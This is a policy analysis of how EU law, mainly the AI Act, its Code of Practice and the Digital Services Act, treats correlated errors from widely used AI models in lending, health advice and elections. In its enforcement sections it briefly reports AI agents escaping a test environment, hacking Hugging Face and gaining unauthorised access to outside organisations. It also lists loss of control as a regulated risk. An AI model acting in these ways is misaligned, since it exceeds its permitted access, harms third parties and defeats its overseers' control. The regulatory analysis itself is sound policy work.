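The plan is designed for a particular kind of harm. Röttger and colleagues start from the idea that chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. A slight bias may make little difference to any one user, but when millions of people use the same model, the effects add up and can change what a society believes. The authors give four examples:

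- A model argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, and sways some of its users.
- A model repeats gender stereotypes when people ask it to write stories.
- A model treats American customs as the norm, which makes cultures more alike and serves other users less well.
- A model gives misleading answers about climate change.

None of this requires a frontier model or a malicious user. The threat model therefore resembles correlated error, though its focus is more on slow changes in belief than on single wrong answers that people act on at once.

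The number of people who use a model matters because the model's bias adds up across them, while the separate biases of many advisers mostly cancel out. Suppose 5 million people each ask a different adviser about AI regulation, and each adviser is equally likely to lean slightly for or against it, independently of the others. The typical surplus on one side is √5,000,000, or about 2,200 conversations. If all 5 million people instead ask the same model and it leans against regulation, the surplus is 5 million. Human advisers read the same newspapers and share many biases too, so the real difference is smaller.

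Such a bias is also hard to notice from individual conversations. A model that changes the mind of one user in 200 changes 25,000 minds among 5 million users, yet a reviewer who reads 200 conversations might see nothing worse than a slightly one-sided answer. Finding the bias requires asking the model the same question many times in different ways, which is a different kind of test from checking whether it can help someone make a weapon. The authors think most of the duties in a draft of the Code of Practice were general enough to cover such biases.

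### Whether reach alone could cause a catastrophe

According to Röttger and colleagues, "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They do not argue for this at length, but the rest of the study suggests the following reasoning:

1. A model's reach is the number of people who interact with it directly.
2. Wide use does harm mainly through biases that affect each user slightly.
3. Slight effects on many people build up slowly, which leaves time to notice and correct them.
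4. Reach alone therefore does not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

Counting only direct users is reasonable for a measure that companies have to report every month, but it does not show that indirect exposure is harmless. If doctors in 500 hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, the model may have a few thousand direct users but affect millions of patients. Its mistakes would mostly harm those patients, who never use it directly.

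Premise 2 holds for the four examples, but not for every error. An assistant that recommends an unsafe dose of a painkiller can seriously harm someone in a single conversation. The premise also depends on the study's exclusion of critical settings such as health care and finance, where one error is most likely to do a lot of damage. It is largely untested in those settings.

Premise 3 is plausible for political or cultural bias, which researchers can measure and developers can reduce over months. It fails when many people act on the same error at once. Suppose an assistant used by a million of a bank's customers wrongly tells people that the bank is about to collapse. If 5% of those customers each withdraw €10,000 that day, the bank loses €500 million in deposits. A strong bank could probably cope, but a weak one might fail before a correction the next morning. All of these customers interacted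 with the model directly, so the example fits the study's definition of reach.

A large number of users never harms anyone without some error or bias, so the claim that reach alone does not cause harm is almost empty. The bank's failure, for example, also depends on the false answer and the bank's own weakness. By the same standard, dangerous capabilities alone do not cause catastrophes, because someone has to use them.

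The claim is best read as applying to chat assistants with mild biases, and it is reasonable for them. It gives little reassurance about a model that makes important decisions for people who never use it.

### Five million chat users and sixty lenders

Two invented models illustrate the difference, in a country where households make 400,000 mortgage applications a year. The first is a chat assistant with 5 million users. The developer of the second sells it to 60 lenders, which use it to decide half of all applications, or 200,000 a year. Both are general-purpose models below the compute threshold, so they would enter the systemic-risk tier only if the Commission designated them.

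The chat model has 5 million users by Röttger and colleagues' measure, so it could pass a threshold set in the millions. The mortgage model has 60 × 50 = 3,000 users if 50 employees at each of the 60 lenders use it directly, but only 60 if the lenders' software sends it the applications automatically. Its developer might not even have to report. The applicants do not count in either case, because receiving an automated decision is indirect exposure. The mortgage model also falls far short of the presumption in Annex XIII, since its 60 business users are 0.6% of the 10,000 required.

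The user count correctly identifies the chat model as one that could spread political bias or unsafe medical advice widely, and the mortgage model as one that could not. But it gives a request for a birthday poem the same weight as a question about chest pain, and it does not measure how much people rely on the answers.

If an update makes the mortgage model wrongly reject 2% of its applicants, it affects 4,000 households a year, some of which lose the home they wanted to buy. If the chat model wrongly answers a question that one user in 1,000 asks each year, it misleads 5,000 people. The numbers are similar, but the harm from the second error is trivial if the question is about the plot of a film.

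Google argued much the same in 2023, saying that a model with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. Google had a commercial interest in avoiding a tier based on user numbers, and wanted performance tests instead. The objection is sound, but it does not follow that performance tests should replace user counts. Testing the mortgage model before its release might reveal the error, but could not show that half of a country's mortgages will depend on the model.

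Kutterer describes a more useful approach from a 2023 Commission study of Russian disinformation. The study considered the severity of a risk together with the size of its audience, so a graver risk needed a smaller audience to count as systemic. Under this approach, an AI model used by 60 lenders could matter as much as one used by millions of chat users. Three further measures would help to judge how serious a model's reach is.

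The most direct measure of a model's reach is the share of a given type of decision that depends on it, here 200,000 out of 400,000, or 50%. For people who apply to several lenders, the chance that every lender uses the model rises more than proportionally with this share. If applicants choose lenders at random in proportion to their market share, the chance that three in a row use the model is 0.5³, or 12.5%. At a share of 90%, it is 0.9³, or 73%. Trying other lenders would then usually not help applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

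The share of mortgage decisions that a model makes is harder to obtain than a user count. The developer may not know what its customers use the model for, so lenders or their supervisors would have to supply the figure. They would need to agree on whether a model that only recommends a decision counts as making it. The share also depends on which market is chosen, because half the mortgages in a small country may be less than 1% of those in the EU.

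Some users can replace a model much faster than others. A chat user who doubts an answer can ask another assistant or a pharmacist within minutes, but a lender that loses confidence in its model may need months to test and approve another. The replacement must also make different mistakes. A second model that keeps the lender running in an outage may still repeat the first one's errors, as Kim and colleagues' results for models from different companies suggest.

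The speed of reversal depends on how long it takes to notice an error, fix the model and undo the harm. The mortgage model makes about 16,700 decisions a month, so a fault that lenders discover after a week has affected roughly 3,800 decisions. If the model approves loans that borrowers cannot repay, the first losses might not appear for 18 months, after 300,000 decisions. The developer can then correct the model in a day, but the loans may last 25 years. Errors by chat models vary just as much in how easily they can be reversed. A misleading answer about climate change can be corrected later, but correcting a wrong answer about polling hours doesn't help a voter who has already arrived too late.

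The AI Act leaves some room for these measures. The 10,000-user threshold in point (f) of Annex XIII only creates a presumption, so the Commission could find that a model with 60 business users has a high impact due to its reach. The Act also does not limit reach to direct interaction, so the Commission could argue that the model reaches everyone whose mortgage it decides. The Commission can also adopt delegated acts that specify and update the criteria in the Annex. Explaining how to weigh a model's share of decisions under point (f) would fit that power fairly well, but a new criterion, such as the time needed to reverse an error, would be easier to challenge.

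## What providers of systemic-risk models must do

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties, on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
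- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattacks.

Adversarial testing is a poor way to find correlated errors, because they arise when people ask ordinary questions in good faith. The duty to assess and reduce risks is broad enough to cover such errors if they count as systemic risks.

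The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four duties in detail as ten commitments. Independent experts drafted the Code at the Commission's invitation. It is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it has another adequate way of meeting its duties.

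### How a risk gets onto the list

A signatory first writes a framework document describing how it will manage systemic risks, then identifies the risks that each model poses. The second step is important because the provider has to analyse and reduce only the risks it has identified.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
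- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The provider must also compile its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including risks to critical sectors, non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from false content. The provider then decides which of the risks on its list are systemic for its model, and the Code does not prescribe the result. The provider must describe this process to the AI Office, so it cannot skip it unnoticed.

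Correlated errors could easily enter the initial list, because mispriced loans fall under economic security and unsafe medical advice under public health. To count as systemic, however, a risk must have three "essential characteristics" that the drafters took from Article 3(65), and one of them is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code therefore has the same obstacle as the Act's definition. Reach is only a "contributing characteristic", as are features such as speed and irreversibility. Providers take these into account, but they do not replace the essential characteristics.

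An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk. It groups discriminatory bias, hallucination (making things up) and unreliable performance under "propensities", and lists the numbers of business users and end-users separately, under the model's surroundings. That entry includes people who use a product built on the model, so it is broader than the count of registered end-users in Annex XIII.

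The list of sources does not include dependence on a model, or mention many organisations relying on the same one. The nearest entries are the level of human oversight, the vulnerability of the environment that the model affects, and the use of a model for tasks it is not suited to. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add dependence as a source, but nothing prompts providers to do so.

In their study of reach, Röttger and colleagues examined whether the duties in the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would help if a model entered the systemic-risk tier partly because it had many users. The draft put little emphasis on reach. All four compulsory risks came from frontier capabilities, as the drafters intended, and risks to democracy and non-discrimination were secondary considerations. But most of the duties were general enough to cover harms from wide use. A provider could,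 for instance, report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

Like the draft, the final text focuses on frontier capabilities and treats reach as a minor matter. It is slightly stronger in that providers "will draw upon" the examples of other risks, which the draft offered only for "potential consideration". The duties are general enough to work for a correlated error, but a provider has to apply them only after accepting that the error is specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues themselves argue that harms from reach do not require such capabilities, and a provider could cite that argument to justify leaving these harms off its list.

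### From the list to the release

For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It tests the model, gathers outside evidence such as research and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a rough score or a range, such as a 1–5% chance of losses between €200 million and €1 billion. This format suits lending errors well, arguably better than it suits loss of control, because banks have decades of data on loan losses.

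The provider then compares the risk with the acceptance criteria it set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. Such tiers suit dangerous abilities but not lending errors, which reflect a lack of ability. For other risks, the Code allows different criteria where tiers are unsuitable, so a provider could set a maximum error rate for credit decisions. All criteria must include a safety margin for changes and uncertainty.

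If a risk is not acceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. Staged release could limit a correlated error, because if five of 100 banks receive an update first, a fault initially affects only those five. But bad loans may take a year or two to show up, and few developers would hold back an update for that long.

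Before putting a model on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a report on the model's expected use, the test results and the reasons the risks are acceptable. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update a report when something materially undermines those reasons, such as a change in how people use the model. 100 banks starting to use a chat model for credit scoring could be such a change, if the provider knew about it and had treated lending errors as a systemic risk.

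The Code's lighter treatment of weaker models suits misuse risks better than the risk of errors. A provider may skip independent external evaluation for a particular risk if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to that risk. To qualify, the model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. This makes sense for weapons, since a weaker model gives an attacker less help. In medicine, a lower score may mean more wrong answers, so a model could meet the benchmark condition by being less accurate. Only the other two conditions would then stop the provider from treating it as safer.

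Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what a framework based on the Code might contain. It takes the perspective of an imaginary developer that wants to address potential catastrophic risks. Such a developer would have little reason to measure how often its model misjudges a small company's credit. The template is only indirect evidence of what real companies assess, but it illustrates how naturally the Code leads to a framework about catastrophes.

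### When an error becomes a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for the first report, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

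| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must report harm even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

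It is uncertain which incidents providers must report under the EU AI Act, even when the events are dramatic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI filed a report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Act may not have required one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

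Many small errors are even harder to fit into these rules. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year about a common painkiller and recommends an unsafe dose in 1% of its answers. If one in 20 of the 10,000 people who get a wrong answer follows it, 500 people take too much. If one in 50 of those becomes seriously ill, there are ten serious incidents. The hospitals record ten overdoses and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If one patient mentions the assistant and the developer hears about it, the AI Office gets a report about one person. The other 490 people, who felt unwell for a day, do not count as serious incidents.

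The Code has no rule for adding up minor harms. It lets a provider combine several similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious. A report must also include related patterns the provider has detected, such as data on near misses, but the first report can omit them. The AI Office can therefore learn of a pattern of minor harms only after at least one incident has been serious enough to report.

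The definition could arguably be read more broadly, so that an update that makes 100 banks lose €2 million each counts as a single malfunction that caused €200 million of harm. The Code's wording slightly supports this reading because it refers to the involvement of the provider's model. But Article 3(49) refers to a malfunction of "an AI system", and each bank's lending tool may be a separate system. It is also uncertain whether a loss on a loan is harm to "property". A cautious developer might report such a case, but the AI Office would find it hard to punish one that did not.

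Infringements of fundamental-rights obligations are an exception, because neither the Act nor the Code requires them to be serious before they are reportable. If a model slightly disadvantages applicants of one ethnic group, and this breaches EU discrimination law, even a single case could be reportable. A small error that breaks no such law, such as underpricing loans, does not fall under this exception.

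No one is well placed to see the whole pattern. The developer may see millions of answers but rarely learns what happened afterwards, and it sees none of the answers when a bank runs a private copy of an open-weight model. Each bank sees its own losses but not its competitors', and a hospital treating a patient does not see the patient's conversation with the model.

The Code requires developers to consider methods such as collecting user feedback, talking to affected groups and analysing usage in ways that protect privacy. They must also look for serious incidents in media reports and on social media, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. A developer that runs its own assistant must monitor the model in that product. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's separate channels for complaints,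 whistleblowers and companies that build on a model. All of these channels depend on someone noticing that an answer was wrong and connecting it with the model.

### The duties applied to the four test cases

In the outage case, a model is unavailable for two days. The Code's security measures are mainly meant to stop thieves, insiders or the model itself from copying its parameters, and they include no target for keeping the service running. Developers must report disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible, which a two-day outage rarely is. The developer would have to report the outage if someone died as a result, or if a serious cyberattack on the model caused it.

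The Code best handles harms like the misuse case, in which an attacker uses a model to break into a bank. The provider must always assess the risk of cyber offence, so it must test how much the model helps attackers. The testers must be at least as good as the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and the safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. A single break-in may not be a "large-scale" attack, but if it is a serious breach, the provider must report it within five days of learning of its model's role.

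In the lending case, the provider could examine credit decisions as a risk to economic security. If it concluded that the risk was systemic, it would have to set acceptance criteria, test for errors and watch for them after release. If it concluded that misjudged loans are not specific to high-impact capabilities, it would have no further duty under the Code to look for them. Most providers would probably choose the second conclusion, because it is cheaper and easier to defend under the text. Incident reporting would add little, because each bank may blame its losses on the economy.

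In the advice case, the rules cover a wrong painkiller dose more clearly than a wrong closing time for polling stations. A resulting death or serious illness is reportable, and public health is one of the five types of risk the provider must consider. A voter who arrives too late suffers no harm to health or property, and it is not clear that a chatbot's mistake infringes any obligation that protects the right to vote.

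The polling error probably falls outside the compulsory risk of harmful manipulation. That risk must involve "strategic distortion" and the targeting of large populations or important decision-makers, and an honest mistake is not strategic. An assistant that tells every voter the same wrong time does arguably meet the definition of deception in the Code's glossary, which covers behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others" and does not require intent. The provider would still have to consider the error as a possible risk to democratic processes.

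### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed that the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

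Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. To use this power against a correlated error, the Commission would first have to argue that the wrong answers are a systemic risk, so the meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" matters for enforcement too.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests about a week later and says they went to more than 30 recipients.

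OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention. The AI Office asked them for information about the Hugging Face hack and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal investigations could begin as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these powers yet.

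Both incidents involve models that broke into other organisations' systems. No known enforcement step concerns a model that was running normally and gave many users the same wrong answer. This is weak evidence about how the Commission reads the Act, since its enforcement powers are only four months old and any regulator would have put the hacks first.

### Whether the focus should stay narrow

Supporters of a narrow focus can argue first that the risks it covers are more severe. A biological attack could kill a great many people and leave no chance to correct the mistake, whereas most errors in ordinary use do limited harm. In a statement in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models and for risks specific to frontier capabilities. A rule for so few companies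 can require expensive tests that would be unreasonable for hundreds.

The regulator also has limited capacity. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is between two and seven people per provider if the chairs' estimate is right. An expert on cyberattacks may not be a good judge of credit scoring or medical advice, so a wider focus would require staff with other expertise. Röttger and colleagues note this problem and add that more emphasis on bias could make the rules politically contentious in countries that see bias as a social question rather than a technical safety one.

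Providers also have limited capacity. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that provisions beyond the Act's requirements use up limited risk-management resources without clearly adding value. The submission is part of a lobbying effort, but the trade-off is real. The Code suggests spending at least 20 business days evaluating most risks, and a general-purpose model can make mistakes about almost anything, so providers cannot test for every mistake.

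Critics reply that the law itself is broader. The digital-rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft left bias, discrimination and privacy out of the compulsory list, although Recital 110 mentions them. The final list leaves them out too. But a recital's list of possible risks does not oblige every provider to assess each one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers a better argument for checking the shared model. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compares general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every type of car that uses one. Checking a model once takes less work than having 100 banks look for the same fault, and only the developer can fix it. The comparison is imperfect because an engine does much the same job in every car, whereas a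 model's mistakes in judging loans depend partly on the bank's instructions and data, which the developer may never see.

The case for a narrow focus is therefore strong for testing before release, since no developer can check every use in advance, but much weaker for incident reporting. A duty to report a known error once its combined harm is serious would need no new tests and add nothing to the compulsory list. It would not have revealed the mispriced loans before the losses arrived, but it would have given the AI Office a reason to ask about them after the first few banks had traced their losses to the same update.

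## Platform duties that begin at 45 million users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places extra risk-management duties on any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, however simple its technology. Wikipedia, the clothing retailer Zalando and Google Search all have these duties. Under the AI Act, by contrast, lawyers can dispute whether wide use alone is enough to bring a model into the stricter tier.

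The Commission designates each such service by a formal decision, using the user numbers that companies must publish at least every six months. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The company must then assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds.

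An independent auditor checks every year whether the company has complied, but the company picks the auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The company must publish its risk assessments and audit reports. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

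### The risks a company must assess

Article 34(1) groups the systemic risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of information, non-discrimination and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to public health, minors and gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

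Only the first heading in Article 34 requires anything illegal. The article covers risks that stem from the "design or functioning" of the service and its related systems, including algorithms, as well as from the way people use it. A correlated error can therefore count even if nobody has attacked or misused the service. Article 34 also does not require a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the main obstacle to covering correlated errors under the AI Act.

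The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly survey of the risks that companies and outside groups have identified. Its July edition lists the large-scale spread of wrong election dates and voting times, and false health information that people pass on without meaning harm. Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, told the Board that several chatbots had given wrong or invented information about candidates, procedures and eligibility to vote. The chatbots made these mistakes when answering basic questions, without anyone trying to trick them.

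### Whether answers have to be accurate

The Commission has already treated false answers by AI as falling under the Act. In March 2024, it asked several large services how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, including "hallucinations". Two months later, it sent Microsoft a legally binding request for documents because it suspected that the company's search engine, Bing, had breached the Act over such risks. The request did not establish a breach, but it would make little sense if Articles 34 and 35 covered only harmful material posted by users.

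A company can also break the law before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, the Commission found that the online marketplace Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. According to the European Board for Digital Services, this was the first decision to find a breach of the risk-assessment rules. If the provider of a designated assistant ignored the risk that it might give wrong medical doses, the Commission could likewise object to that omission without first tracing an overdose to a particular conversation. But the Temu case concerned illegal goods, so it does not settle how much accuracy the Commission can demand from an assistant.

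The Act sets no maximum error rate. It requires companies only to take reasonable measures, which may leave many answers wrong. Search engine companies, for example, told the Board that they prioritize official sources for election-related searches. An assistant that shows a link to the electoral authority under every answer about voting might satisfy the Commission, even if some users read a wrong poll closing time and ignore the link. Many other mistakes, such as a wrong date in a history essay, fall under none of the four headings.

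Freedom of expression also limits what the Commission can require. The Board warns that companies must take particular care with lawful political speech, and says that the risks to elections concern how services work at scale, not individual pieces of content. These are good reasons to leave contested opinions alone, but weak reasons to tolerate a wrong closing time, which is not a matter of opinion. On balance, the Act requires a company to look for errors that could do one of the listed kinds of harm on a large scale and to make a serious effort to reduce them, but it does not require accurate answers in general.

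### How ChatGPT came to be a search engine

OpenAI publishes EU user numbers only for ChatGPT's search function. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reporting period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| To October 2024 | 11.2 million |
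| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT's EU user count passed the 45 million threshold in the autumn of 2025 and is now about four times that level. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so there is no risk assessment or audit to judge yet.

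In its brief published reasoning, the European Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's questions, "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. The decision does not discuss how capable the underlying model is, because capability is not a criterion under the Act.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any other stand-alone assistant. The law firm Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants that search the web to study the decision closely. An assistant can also come under the duties without its own designation if it is part of a designated service, as the request about Bing shows. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is built into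 X.

### Answers that come from memory

Lawmakers finished the Digital Services Act in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and neither of its two categories, online platforms and search engines, fits a chatbot well. An online platform stores information that its users provide and makes it available to the public at their request, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and shows each one to a single person. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) find that the platform definition better fits custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can share with everyone. They conclude that ChatGPT is partly a platform as well as a search engine.

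Calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers were other people's content, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. Companies that host other people's content are generally not liable for it, so OpenAI could have tried to claim that protection for text its own model had written.

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT does this when it looks something up online, but it also answers many questions from what its model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this is also search, since the model retrieves stored knowledge to meet the same need. That is a reasonable description of why people use chatbots but a less convincing reading of the law, because answering from training doesn't involve searching websites, and the Act's definition of a search engine's active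 users refers to information that the service has indexed.

The difference could determine which answers the duties cover. The Next Web gives the example of a user who asks for the names of local election candidates, which the designation should cover, and then discusses whom to vote for, which it may not. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the duties could still reach the chat function, because Article 34 includes risks from a service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. In its announcement, the Commission claims the power to investigate related systems "where applicable", which gives this argument some support. But the Commission had not published the full decision when The Next Web examined the designation in September, so its exact scope was unclear.

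It makes more practical sense to read the duties broadly, as covering answers with or without a search. ChatGPT searches automatically for some answers, and users may not notice when it does. If the duties covered only answers that used search, the same wrong advice about a drug dose could be covered in one conversation but not in the next. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by having the model search less often, which would probably make its answers about current events worse.

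The unclear boundary also affects which assistants reach the threshold. Suppose a rival has 60 million monthly users in the EU, but only 30 million of them receive an answer based on a web search in a typical month. The rival is well below 45 million if only those 30 million count, and well above it if all its users do. Lorente and Gardhouse favour counting everyone if the assistant itself chooses when to search. The choice of method no longer affects whether ChatGPT reaches the threshold.

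In September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would directly regulate general chatbots and AI companions, but its aim is to protect children from risks such as emotional dependence. Morrison Foerster does not expect it to be adopted before 2028.

### The advice case

If the assistant in the advice case is ChatGPT, both of its mistakes fall under risks listed in Article 34. An unsafe dose of a painkiller is a risk to public health, and a wrong closing time for polling stations is a risk to elections. The polling error is the clearer case because an assistant would probably look up the time on the web. It might give a common dose from memory, and the Commission would then have to rely on the argument about related systems.

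The Digital Services Act is also better suited than the AI Act's rules on serious incidents to addressing harm that is minor for each person. Article 34 covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health, and OpenAI must weigh both their probability and their severity. OpenAI can therefore add up small harms across all its users before any hospital reports a case.

It is less certain that the company would find the error in time. The yearly assessment could miss a fault that arrives with an update in February and does most of its damage by April. OpenAI must make an extra assessment before it introduces a new "functionality" that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, but a new version of the model may give different answers through the same features. It would be sensible to read "functionality" as covering major model updates, though the Act does not explicitly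 include them.

Outside checks may help more with this kind of error than with many others. Without any special access, a researcher can ask an assistant the same question about a painkiller hundreds of times and count the unsafe answers. The researcher cannot learn this way how real users phrase the question or how often they ask it, but vetted researchers could request that data from OpenAI. The right to publicly accessible data adds little, because most chatbot conversations are private. The annual audit is likely to be even less useful, because the auditor checks whether OpenAI has met its duties and need not test medical answers itself.

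### The lending case

The Digital Services Act does not cover a credit-scoring model that misprices loans at 100 banks. The model does not publish users' content or search the web, so it is not a platform or a search engine. The Act would not cover it even if the banks used it to assess every adult in the EU.

A second obstacle would be that the list of risks in Article 34 mentions neither business losses nor financial stability. If loan officers at all 100 banks pasted applications into ChatGPT and relied on its answers, they would be using a designated service, and the Act does cover risks from the way people use such a service. But the harm in the lending case is banks' losses on loans to small companies. The list would fit better if the model wrongly turned down households, because it includes non-discrimination and consumer protection.

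### One model behind forty apps

The threshold applies to each service separately. For example, 40 health apps in the EU, run by different companies, could each have 3 million monthly users and an assistant based on the same model. Their user counts would add up to 120 million, so even if everyone used two of the apps, 60 million people would depend on that model for advice. Yet each app would be far below 45 million users, so none would have to assess systemic risks, undergo the yearly audit or give researchers data. The European Board for Digital Services confirms that the risk-assessment rules apply "exclusively" to very large platforms and search engines. Some of the apps might not qualify as either, whatever their size, if their assistants never search the web.

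These duties also do not apply to the model's developer if it only sells access to the model, because it does not run any of the apps. If it also ran a designated assistant on the same model, it would have some reason to find the fault, and correcting the model could benefit the apps. But its assessment would need to cover only its own service, where an error that arises from the apps' instructions to the model might never appear.

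Röttger and colleagues propose adding up a model's users across companies, which would avoid this gap, but the Digital Services Act has no such rule. If one assistant with 120 million users lost them to the 40 apps, the market would look less concentrated and the extra duties would eventually end, although people would still get the same wrong answers from the same model.

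## Oversight of critical technology suppliers in finance

Financial regulators in the EU and UK consider how many banks, insurers and exchanges depend on a supplier, whereas the Digital Services Act counts the users of each service separately. If a supplier's failure could harm the whole financial system, the authorities can designate it a critical third party and oversee it directly. Neither the EU nor the UK has yet designated a company whose main business is developing AI models.

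### Why one bank cannot manage a shared dependence

A bank can negotiate better contracts with its suppliers, keep copies of its data elsewhere and pay for a fallback. The European Central Bank advises firms to map their AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several of them, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

Such plans work best when few other banks need them on the same day. Suppose 100 banks run their fraud checks on one supplier's cloud, and each has a contract with the same second supplier in case of an outage. The second supplier has spare capacity for 15 banks, which is ample when only one or two have trouble at a time. If the first supplier fails, all 100 need that capacity at once and 85 get none. Each bank's plan looked sound on its own, and no bank could have spotted the flaw because it couldn't see its competitors' contracts.

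Even a bank that knew about the problem might not spend enough on it. Suppose a better fallback costs €2 million a year and saves the bank €1.5 million in expected losses. If it also saves other banks and their customers €3 million by keeping payments flowing, its total benefit is €4.5 million, more than twice its cost. But the bank that buys it is still €0.5 million worse off.

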